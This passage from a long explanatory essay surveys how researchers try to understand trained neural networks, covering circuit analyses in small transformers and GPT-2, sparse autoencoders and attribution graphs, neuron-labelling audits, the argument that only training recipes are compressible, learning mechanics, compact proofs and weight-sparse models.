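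This is probably the strongest kind of example for the mechanistic view. Anyone can test the network on all 12,769 pairs, so nobody needs the mechanism to predict its answers. But a memorised table would also get every pair right, and only the internal account shows that the network has learned a method.

One step remained unclear. The identities require multiplying waves together, but relu units don't multiply their inputs. The original paper showed that the values of most MLP neurons are close to the products needed, without deriving why relu units should produce them. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues took this up in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024), using a closely related network. (Networks trained on this task do not all add in the same way, which bears on whether a network has one true mechanism.)

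In their account, each neuron receives roughly cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), where φ is a shift that differs from neuron to neuron. This sum equals 2cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ). The neuron applies relu, and the output weights multiply the result by cos(2φ). When the shifts are spread evenly around the circle, the total of these contributions approaches an integral proportional to |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b)). Each neuron's contribution is like one thin rectangle in the standard method of estimating the area under a curve. Adding the contributions produces the wave for a + b, although no neuron multiplies anything.

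The factor that depends on a − b also explains a weakness. For some pairs it is close to zero, so the signal at that frequency nearly disappears and the network has to rely on the other frequencies. The earlier interventions couldn't have revealed this, because they tested which waves mattered, not how the MLP made them. So even the field's best-known explanation was incomplete for a time, although the model it described had only one layer.

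### Twenty-six heads in GPT-2

Wang, Variengien and colleagues tried the same approach on a real language model in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model usually completes with "Mary". The task is to name the person who isn't the giver.

"Interpretability in the Wild" (Wang et al., 2022) explains how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It traces the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which it sorts into seven groups by function. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes a third group, the *name movers*, attend less to "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the output. The circuit also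 contains heads that make the right answer less likely, and backup heads that take over if someone removes the name movers.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit performs like the full model on its own, whether it includes all the heads that matter, and whether it includes any that don't. When they replaced the outputs of all the other heads with averages, the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". The circuit did less well on the second test. A search for counterexamples found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so the circuit was still missing something that mattered.

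The study also left the MLPs running without trying to explain them, and it used sentences built from a small number of templates. Its measure compares the score for "Mary" with the score for "John", so the circuit explains why the model chose one name over the other, but much less about why it produced a name at all instead of "the" or "her". The study still went well beyond toy arithmetic, because it found a method with recognisable steps in a model that no one had designed to be easy to interpret.

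### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Both accounts required months of expert work on one narrow task. To cover more of a model's behaviour, researchers wanted a list of parts they could interpret before choosing a task. Neurons seemed unsuitable because so many respond to unrelated things.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a simpler network that researchers train to rewrite the activations of the network they are studying. It takes a list of activations x, computes a much longer list of feature values f = relu(Wx + b), and uses another table of weights to approximately rebuild x from f. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt x and the total size of the feature values. The second penalty pushes most features to zero on any given input, so each list of activations becomes a sum of a few items from a large dictionary.

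In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted a dictionary of 4,096 features from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. On a rubric with a maximum of 14 points, the median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

The method has since drawn much criticism. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford page that collects some of it, mentions the complaint that training these autoencoders is more art than science. It also notes that they did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a test of how well methods detect and steer concepts in a model. A further problem for the mechanistic view is that a list of the features present in an activation doesn't show how the network computed them. In a post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Olah wrote that he would once have named superposition as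 the field's main problem, followed by the question of how to turn understandable pieces into an understanding of the whole model.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the *attribution graph* in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They first build a *replacement model*, in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLPs. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it imitates a step of the computation. Each feature reads from the model's running total (the residual stream) at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

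The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, but replacement models of this kind predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. The researchers therefore make a *local* replacement model for each prompt. Like Golden, they freeze the original's attention patterns and normalisation factors. They then add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one, so the local model matches the original exactly, but only by construction.

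With those values fixed, each feature affects later features linearly, so the researchers can calculate how much it contributes to each of them. The graph shows these contributions as arrows from the input tokens, through the features, to the output. Once the researchers have discarded weak connections and grouped similar features by hand, a person can read the graph.

For a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph shows features for Texas becoming active and leading to "Austin", alongside a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that replacing the Texas features in the original model with ones for California made it answer "Sacramento". Another result surprised the researchers, according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*. When Claude had to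 complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs leave things out. They don't explain why attention heads attend where they do, because the method holds attention fixed. A graph of an induction head's prediction could show information moving from the earlier "urs" to the output, but not the matching that selected "urs", which is the interesting part. The error terms stand for computation that the transcoder failed to capture. Inactive features don't appear either, even if the answer depended on their being inactive.

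Because the transcoder learned to imitate the MLPs' outputs, it might reach them by different steps. Interventions on the original model, such as the California swap, are therefore stronger evidence than the graph alone. They support only the steps that the researchers tested, and the other arrows in the graph are still hypotheses.

### Cammarata's case for reading neurons directly

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* supported this view by arguing that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had earlier helped to weaken the view as a co-author of the 2020 paper that made one confusing neuron famous. That neuron, in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

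Looking again, he concluded that it detects a V shape common to both. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. The extra cases matter because people can nearly always find a link between two things after the fact. A label is more credible when it correctly sorts images that weren't used to come up with it. Cat legs still need explaining, since the 2020 paper, as quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, listed them among the things that excite the neuron.

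Cammarata's other evidence from vision is more systematic. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. He reports that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly legible. The smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had several. If superposition were the reason InceptionV1's neurons were hard to interpret, one would expect the smaller networks to pack unrelated things into the same neuron.

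His audits of language models are preliminary. In Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He says that models with up to trillions of parameters look similar, and promises details in a companion paper.

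He explains most of the apparent mixtures as *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In an extract that the blogger thezvi reproduces in *I Can See Everything*, he describes a neuron that fired for "pr", for scrambled-looking strings in web addresses and for some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the strings and found words with "pr" in them.

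In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started judged only about 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. thezvi points out that the most quoted comparison, from 1.7 to 90 percent, is not like for like, since the model, the tools and the standard all changed. For a fairer comparison on the same model, Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata has re-examined a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL and now thinks that about 70 percent have one main meaning. The statistical error for a sample of that size is only about four percentage points either way, so the main uncertainty is what counts as one meaning.

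He openly acknowledges that the percentages vary with how much weak activity one includes and how closely related two things must be to count as one. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. His critics think he has set the standard too low. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and thinks several of the examples still have multiple meanings.

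*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises further reactions that MIT Technology Review collected on 19 October. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the leading models. Nanda, whose team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, said the work was interesting but did not significantly change the overall picture.

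Hilton's 0.01 percent is the share of a model's workings that anyone understands, while the essay's 90 percent is the share of neurons whose activity someone can describe, so both could be roughly right. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from single neurons responding to several things. Even if each neuron in the MLPs responded to only one thing, there could still be superposition elsewhere, such as in the running total.

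If the audits hold up, they would still remove an obstacle for the mechanistic view. An autoencoder or transcoder describes an approximation of the network, and researchers then have to show that the original works the same way. Neurons are part of the original, so an explanation in terms of neurons needs no replacement model or error terms. The vision results are better supported than the language results, which rest on preliminary audits with adjustable thresholds. It would be premature to rely heavily on the language results before the companion paper appears.

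### What a label for every neuron would explain

Suppose the audits are right and someone finishes labeling the neurons. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so labels of ten words each would total about three million words. Researchers could search the labels for neurons related to, say, medical advice, watch when they activate, and design interventions on them. They could also predict some of the network's mistakes. If the neuron that helps identify cars really detects V shapes, the network may be more likely to mistake other pointed objects for cars.

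The labels would not show how the network uses the neurons. In the XOR example, changing one output weight turns XOR into OR, but the labels for h₁ and h₂ remain exactly right. Explaining a language model would also require describing the connections between neurons and the attention heads that determine which earlier words influence the neurons.

True and harmless labels for individual neurons also don't guarantee that a combination of them is harmless. Hindustan Times gives Nanda's deliberately absurd example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when active together with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations matter.

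He expects the work to get easier over time, as with a crossword, because each neuron's explanation has to fit those of the neurons connected to it. In the extracts that thezvi reproduces, he suggests that mapping a whole network may be easier than looking for one vague concept such as deception, which probably consists of many finer parts. His expectation is reasonable for relationships between neighbouring neurons, but researchers will only find out whether the constraints also help with behaviour that depends on thousands of neurons across many layers by trying to explain it.

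Labels also depend on the labeller. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical researcher who has hardly studied thermodynamics and finds a direction in a model that tracks the entropy of a system. The researcher would see a jumble where a physicist would see a single quantity. A model may also use concepts that nobody has yet, and nobody could give such a concept a short label until someone had learned it. The Principle of Explanatory Optimism implies that people could learn these concepts, but it gives no indication of how long that would take.

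### Are more details better?

All the accounts so far leave something out, but ranking them by how much they omit would conflict with ordinary scientific practice, in which leaving things out is often what makes an explanation good. Critics of mechanistic philosophy argue that it implies such a ranking. If explaining means describing the mechanism, they say, then every extra detail should improve an explanation, and the best one would describe everything.

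Craver and Kaplan replied in *Are More Details Better?* (2020). They argue that only *relevant* details improve an explanation, and that mechanists need not value detail for its own sake. Which details are relevant depends on the contrast being explained. A complete explanation of why one thing happened rather than a specified alternative includes all and only the factors that make a difference between the two. They also distinguish what scientists should aim to know about a mechanism from what any one diagram or lecture should contain, so a simplified picture can be a good explanation for its audience without including everything there is to know.

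By this standard, it was right to leave the weak frequencies out of the modular addition account. They exist in the network, but it outputs 37 rather than 45 slightly more reliably without them. An account of how the network gets from two numbers to their sum should include how relu units build the wave for a + b, so Yip and colleagues were filling a gap and not just adding detail. The name circuit in GPT-2 is fairly close to a complete explanation of why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John", but it may lack most of what matters for explaining why it predicts "Mary" rather than "the".

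Craver and Kaplan's norm also addresses the worry about a printout of every weight. The printout contains all the relevant details, but it also contains a huge number of irrelevant ones and doesn't show which are which. An attribution graph is an attempt to separate them for one prompt, and the California swap tests whether that attempt succeeded.

The norm is less helpful for explaining a whole model. A complete account of everything a network does would have to include whatever is relevant to any contrast someone might ask about. In modular addition, every contrast is between one remainder and another, and the same five waves account for nearly all of them. A chatbot can go right or wrong in so many ways that the relevant details, taken together, may include most of its weights. Leaving out irrelevant details would then greatly shorten the answer to each particular question but hardly shorten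 the full mechanistic account.

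## The view that only the training recipe is short enough to understand

A description that includes most of a chatbot's weights would be far too long for anyone to take in. Some researchers conclude that people should instead aim to understand the training recipe, which usually fits on a few pages without the data.

### Lillicrap and Kording's argument

The best-known statement of this view is Lillicrap and Kording's *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). They note that a programmer can use fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand such code in an ordinary course. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog.

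Lillicrap and Kording start from the premise that understanding needs a compact description. They base this on experience so far, and allow that other intelligent beings might manage without one. A compact description is useful because people can adapt it. Someone who knows the training recipe for an image classifier can change it to solve a different problem, while someone who has only the trained weights can do little except classify the same kinds of image. Their test for any description of a trained network is demanding. The description should let a programmer write a powerful network directly, without training one.

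They then argue that solutions to complex tasks are not *compressible*, meaning that nobody can describe them much more briefly without losing the behaviour that needs explaining. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules, in order of importance, cannot lose. Nobody knows a similarly short list of rules for playing Go well. However many rules a beginner learns from a book, much of what a strong player knows is in other rules, which authors of Go books have largely failed to write down.

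Lillicrap and Kording also point to the number of games. With 800 moves and 100 options for each, Go has about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably likely games, and a piece of knowledge that rules out half of them still leaves about 10¹⁵⁹⁹·⁷. The number of games is weak evidence compared with the failure of the Go books, because a game can have a vast number of possible courses and still have a short perfect strategy. In Nim, for example, players take turns removing objects from heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. A player can find the winning move by writing the heap sizes in binary and applying XOR to each column, however many heaps there are.

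The next premise is that the complexity comes from the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that red ones appear in a famous song. No principle yields all these facts, so a description has to list them. People know roughly 30,000 categories of objects, and a network that performs as well as people do needs comparable knowledge. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, engineers could not readily compress networks for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, below about 100,000 parameters. Even the compressed networks were too complex for people to understand.

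Lillicrap and Kording conclude that a trained network consists of a short part and a long part. The short part is the architecture, the loss function (which measures the network's errors), the learning rule and the optimisation method, which researchers can write down in a few equations. They can only point to the data, because reading out every image and label would not give anyone an understanding of the whole. For the same reason, Lillicrap and Kording suggest that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

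Their own example of Go complicates this view. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and started with only the rules, which fit on a page. It had nothing like the facts about balloons to absorb. In principle, running its training code again with the same random numbers would produce the same weights, so the code and those numbers describe the trained network completely. Hardly anyone would accept that description as an explanation of a particular move, because getting from the code to the move takes an enormous calculation. A short description can therefore leave almost everything unexplained, which is a problem for anyone who recommends the recipe because it is short.

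### Why a trained network may not be like a gas

One might hope for a level of description between the training recipe and the weights. Physicists cannot track every atom in a gas, but they can predict much of its behavior from its temperature and pressure. According to Lillicrap and Kording, many neuroscientists expect to find a similar level for the brain.

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a middle-level model could simplify the brain the way one can simplify a gas. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and past events affect them only briefly, while each brain cell may be unique and carry effects of events from the animal's whole life. A middle-level model that worked on complex tasks would also have to contain the complexity of the world involved in those tasks. They accept that simplified models could help with narrower functions, such as predicting eye movements.

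They make this point about brains, but much of it applies to trained networks. Before training, the neurons in a layer usually differ only in their randomly drawn weights, so they are a little like the atoms in a gas, but training gives them different functions. The objection is weaker against a gas-like theory of *training*, which could predict averages over many neurons without describing what each one has learned.

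### A terabyte of weights and a paragraph of explanation

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a related argument about today's models in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). An advanced model's weights take up terabytes. Researchers want an explanation that a person can hold in mind, which Hendrycks and Hiscott put at less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. Shrinking a terabyte to a kilobyte is a billionfold compression. If that were possible, they argue, engineers could probably make the model itself far smaller. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could spot a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved "ages ago".

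Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that compression preserves common patterns but loses edge cases, where simple rules fail. Much of a model's complexity handles these cases, and risks often arise in them. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task. Those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, and think that safety research can progress without a mechanistic account.

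Requiring an explanation to fit in a paragraph is too strict. Biologists don't expect to explain a cell that briefly, and they look up the details they need in textbooks and databases. A short explanation also wouldn't necessarily let engineers build a smaller model. Someone can understand how a phone book works (names in alphabetical order, each with a number beside it) without knowing any of the numbers, but this doesn't help them print a shorter one.

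The argument about edge cases is stronger. A person who understands only the alphabetical order cannot tell which number is a misprint. Similarly, a true summary of how a model usually works may not reveal that it behaves dangerously in one rare situation.

### Solving the training of a two-layer network

Researchers can work out quite a lot from the training recipe when the network is very simple. For example, a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can, but it learns differently, and researchers can calculate how.

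Take a network with two layers and one weight in each, a and b. For an input x, it outputs bax. The correct output is sx, so the network succeeds when the product u = ab reaches the target s. Let the loss be ½(s − u)². If training takes very small steps in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, the weights change at these rates:

da/dt = b(s − u)

db/dt = a(s − u)

How fast each weight changes depends on the size of the other. Both a² and b² grow at the same rate, 2u(s − u), so the difference between them never changes. If the weights start out equal, which researchers call *balanced*, they stay equal. Then a² and b² both equal u, and the product changes at this rate:

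du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u)

When u is close to zero, learning is slow even though the error is largest. Learning speeds up as u grows, is fastest when u is half of s, and slows down again near the target. The table shows two such networks, with targets of 3 and 1, that both start with u at one millionth.

| Time | u when the target is 3 | u when the target is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
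| 2 | 0.154 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 2.869 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 3.000 | 0.003 |
| 6 | 3.000 | 0.140 |
| 7 | 3.000 | 0.546 |
| 8 | 3.000 | 0.899 |
| 10 | 3.000 | 0.998 |

At first neither network seems to learn anything, and then each improves quickly. In the network with a target of 1, u grows exponentially from the start but only becomes large enough to notice around time 6. By contrast, a single layer with one weight w follows dw/dt = s − w, so it learns fastest at the beginning and has no plateau.

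*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Saxe and colleagues extended this result to whole matrices of weights in 2014. They assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the starting weights line up with the task. Training then splits into independent channels, like those of the singular value decomposition. Each channel follows its own equation of this kind, where s measures how strongly a pattern in the inputs correlates with a pattern in the correct outputs. The network learns the strongest relationships first, as in the table.

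This is a good explanation of why training goes as it does. It derives the plateau, the jump and the order of learning from the recipe and a few facts about the data, and it shows that removing a layer would remove the plateau. Simon and colleagues report that nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones, but the exact solution does not apply to them.

### A mechanics of learning

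Simon and 13 colleagues think that results like this are the beginnings of a general theory, which they call *learning mechanics* by analogy with the branches of physics that describe motion. It would predict how training proceeds and what the resulting network is like overall, mostly through averages and other coarse measurements. They think it is almost hopeless to seek a theory that tracks every parameter of a large model. Since nothing about the training process is hidden, they attribute the difficulty of explaining deep learning to its complexity.

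Besides solvable cases, they cite regularities in the training of realistic networks. One concerns *sharpness*, a measure of how steeply the loss curves around the current weights. If the loss along some direction is ½λθ², where λ is the sharpness, a training step of size η multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ. When λ exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. With a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20, and at a sharpness of 21 every step multiplies θ by −1.1.

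When researchers trained typical networks on the full dataset at every step, the sharpness rose to about this limit, 2/η, and then hovered there. Later theoretical work explained that training doesn't fail at this point because the growing oscillations push the weights towards regions where the loss curves less. Someone who knows only the step size can therefore predict a property of the weights the network will reach.

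Other settings affect whether a network learns features at all. In one experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, a network with 200 neurons learned to imitate one with three. When the researchers multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its neurons moved a long way during training and clustered around the directions of the smaller network's neurons. When they multiplied it by 30, the error still fell, but the neurons hardly moved. The architecture and task were the same, so a researcher could predict from the multiplier whether the trained network would have much structure to find.

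The theory already has practical uses. For example, developers can tune the learning rate on a small model and use it on a much larger one if they scale the other settings correctly. Lillicrap and Kording thought the recipe would provide this kind of control.

But these results also show how much about the recipe was unclear when Lillicrap and Kording wrote that people undeniably understand the code. Simon and colleagues say that developers still find most training methods by trial and error and have no general theory of deep nonlinear learning. A model's error falls in a regular way as it gets larger and trains on more data, but nobody can reliably calculate the rate from the data and architecture alone. Ierusalem and Senin made a similar objection in *What Does It Mean to Understand?* (2019), a short reply to Lillicrap and Kording. They argue that a programmer can trace the effects of a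 mistake in ordinary code, but often can't do so for a mistake in a network's architecture. They would accept that someone understands neural networks if that person, told that the best model for a task has 100 layers, could correctly reply that 101 would be better.

Simon and colleagues expect to make major progress on their list of open problems within about a decade. Even then, they don't think learning mechanics alone could answer questions about meaning, such as what makes a network classify an image as a dog. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and hope that knowing how mechanisms develop will help researchers understand them, much as knowing how organisms evolved helps biologists understand organisms.

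### Trading the length of a proof against its strength

One way to test how far a network can be compressed is to see how short a proof of its good performance can be. A proof that tries every input requires no understanding of the network. A shorter proof has to use some fact about how the network works, and if that fact is only roughly true, the proof can guarantee less. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to assess both the accuracy and the simplicity of a mechanistic explanation.

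Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on 151 small transformers trained from different random starting points. Each had one attention head and no MLP, and had to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models got 99.92 percent of all possible sequences right.

The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, and copies what it attends to into the output. If the two largest numbers in a sequence are 50 and 49, for example, the 50 gets about 77 percent of the attention the two receive together.

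Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that relied on this account to different degrees. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations a computer needs to carry it out. The table shows four of the strategies.

| Method of proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million sequences | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Check a smaller set of sequences that covers the rest | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
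| Also use the account of how the head works | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining errors | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 34.9% |

A proof about four million times shorter still guarantees 95.3 percent accuracy, but making it another 16 times shorter lowers the guarantee by 25 percentage points. The models are equally accurate throughout, so a weaker guarantee only means that the proof can no longer rule out certain errors. This is a small, measurable version of the argument about edge cases, because the shorter account is mostly right but doesn't exclude the exceptions.

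Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful account of the network gave stronger guarantees. But a nearly correct account was sometimes useless. The model's table of attention scores has one channel about 620 times stronger than the next, so attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number. Yet when Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the matrices that make up this table, and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the guarantee became worthless. The real errors mostly don't build up like this, but the researchers couldn't show why without multiplying out the full matrices. They suspect that in many cases no short, understandable reason exists.

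If they are right, a short explanation will always leave out part of the reason a network works. That supports Lillicrap and Kording, though for a reason other than the complexity of the world, since finding the largest of four numbers requires no knowledge of the world. Proof is also a higher standard than most people expect an explanation to meet. Doctors understand a good deal about the heart without being able to prove that small irregularities never add up to a heart attack.

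### Training a network to be compressible

Researchers can train a network that is easier to describe instead of compressing an ordinary one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

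The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its error low, replacing each removed part with its average value. The circuits left in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those left in ordinary, or *dense*, models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and nine connections, where a node is a neuron or a single channel that carries information. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another has a positive output for double marks and a negative output for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text, where that output determines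 the closing mark. The circuit can do the task without the rest of the model, and removing it makes the model fail.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It roughly calculates what share of the tokens so far are opening brackets. Two opening brackets make up 25 percent of eight tokens but only 5 percent of 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a simple one, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is strong evidence that the short description captured part of how the model works, because it let the researchers predict failures on inputs they hadn't used to find it.

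Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the model larger can improve both, but the researchers had trouble keeping the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) adds that large parts of even these small models remain uninterpreted.

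The results show that networks can do some simple tasks in a way that people can fully describe. The extra computation this takes is roughly what Lillicrap and Kording would predict, but part of it comes from training methods and software that handle sparse networks inefficiently, so it doesn't measure how much complexity the tasks themselves require.

### How well the small circuits hold up

A replication in February 2026, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found that the method for removing the rest of the model can produce misleading ones. The replication used it to look for a circuit that performs a pointless task, predicting "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. About 30 nodes were enough to do this with over 95 percent accuracy, while a circuit for correctly choosing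 "he" or "she" needed about ten. Finding a small circuit for a sensible task therefore doesn't prove that the model uses it.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should continue with "him". If the two people always have opposite genders, a circuit can succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name. This shortcut fails when both people have the same gender, but the full model got 81 percent of those sentences right. The author ran the removal procedure 100 times using only opposite-gender sentences. It often produced a circuit that almost always failed on same-gender sentences, so that circuit could not have been what the full model used.

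The author criticises the removal procedure, not sparse training itself. The replication also differed from the original study by setting the removed parts to zero instead of to their average values. The author chose zero because it made the circuits smaller, but later suspected that averages would have given more faithful circuits of around 100 nodes. How compressible a network seems can therefore depend on how researchers remove parts of it.

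In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single nonzero MLP weights without choosing tasks in advance. They set each weight to zero to find where in ordinary text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places. The researchers counted a weight as interpretable only if restoring it just where the rule applied recovered most of the lost performance, restoring it everywhere else recovered little, and the rule also worked on new text.

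In one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, 15 percent of the nonzero weights had a single short rule that passed by the strictest measure. The figure was 9.6 percent for a sparse model trained on simple stories, 1.5 percent for a dense version of that model, and 0.4 percent for Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Sparse training clearly helps, but roughly 85 percent or more of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no such rule. Some of those weights may take part in several behaviours, each of which has a short description. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

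### Explaining one behaviour at a time

One reply to Lillicrap and Kording is that a single behaviour may be compressible even if the whole model is not. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections, although nobody can summarise everything its model has learned about Python. Sparse circuits can also be found in ordinary dense models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and uses the neurons to trace circuits in these models.

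This reply works well for people who ask about specific behaviour, because they only need a way to get a short explanation when they want one, not a single document that explains the whole model. It works less well for someone who wants to know whether *any* input would make a model help with a crime, since good explanations of other behaviour, however many, would not settle that question.

Some individual behaviours may also be too complicated to describe briefly. In a comment on leogao's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a forum post about OpenAI's work, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions presumably involve much more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

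### What the recipe leaves unexplained

A more serious problem for the recipe view is that the recipe often doesn't explain why a model gave a particular answer. Suppose a bank trains a network on past loans, and the network turns down an applicant. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant that the network has a certain architecture and learned by reducing its errors on those loans, but it could say the same to every applicant the network accepted. A second network trained from a different random starting point might even have approved the loan, though the short recipe would be the same for both.

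Adding the random numbers and all the data to the recipe would distinguish the two networks, but the recipe would no longer be short. We would also have to repeat the whole training run to find out what it implied for this applicant. That would explain the answer no better than giving the applicant the weights to run.

Training recipes are much better at explaining tendencies. The training objective explained why GPT-4 counted 30 letters more reliably than 29, and a reward signal explained the goblins. But a general description of the learning procedure would have been little help with the goblins, because OpenAI had to find the specific reward responsible. That reward belongs to the long, detailed part of the recipe that Lillicrap and Kording thought people could only point to.

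### Readers that don't need brevity

Lillicrap and Kording themselves suggest that a future AI system might understand a trained network even if no human could. A person cannot use three million words of neuron labels as a whole, but a language model can process them in batches and pick out what is relevant to a question. Researchers already use software for some of this work. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim relied on a language model because their sparse models have tens of thousands of nonzero weights, and Gross and colleagues used a computer to carry out their proofs.

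Human readers would still have some role. Simon and colleagues argue that people must keep some oversight of AI systems unless they are willing to let those systems police themselves, and that a theory people can understand would help. If an AI system studied a network and reported that it was safe, people would need some way to check the report.

They might not need to follow the whole explanation to do so. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested each of the language model's rules on text the model had not seen. People could test a longer explanation in the same way, by asking the AI system for predictions about new inputs and running the network to check them. If the predictions kept coming true, people would have good reason to rely on the explanation for inputs of that kind, even though they wouldn't understand the network themselves.

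## The view that explanation belongs at a higher level than circuits

Some researchers and philosophers want to explain large networks through concepts, goals, reasons or other patterns that leave out most of the internal detail. People already make good predictions this way about systems whose parts they can't follow, such as the weather.

### The argument from complex systems

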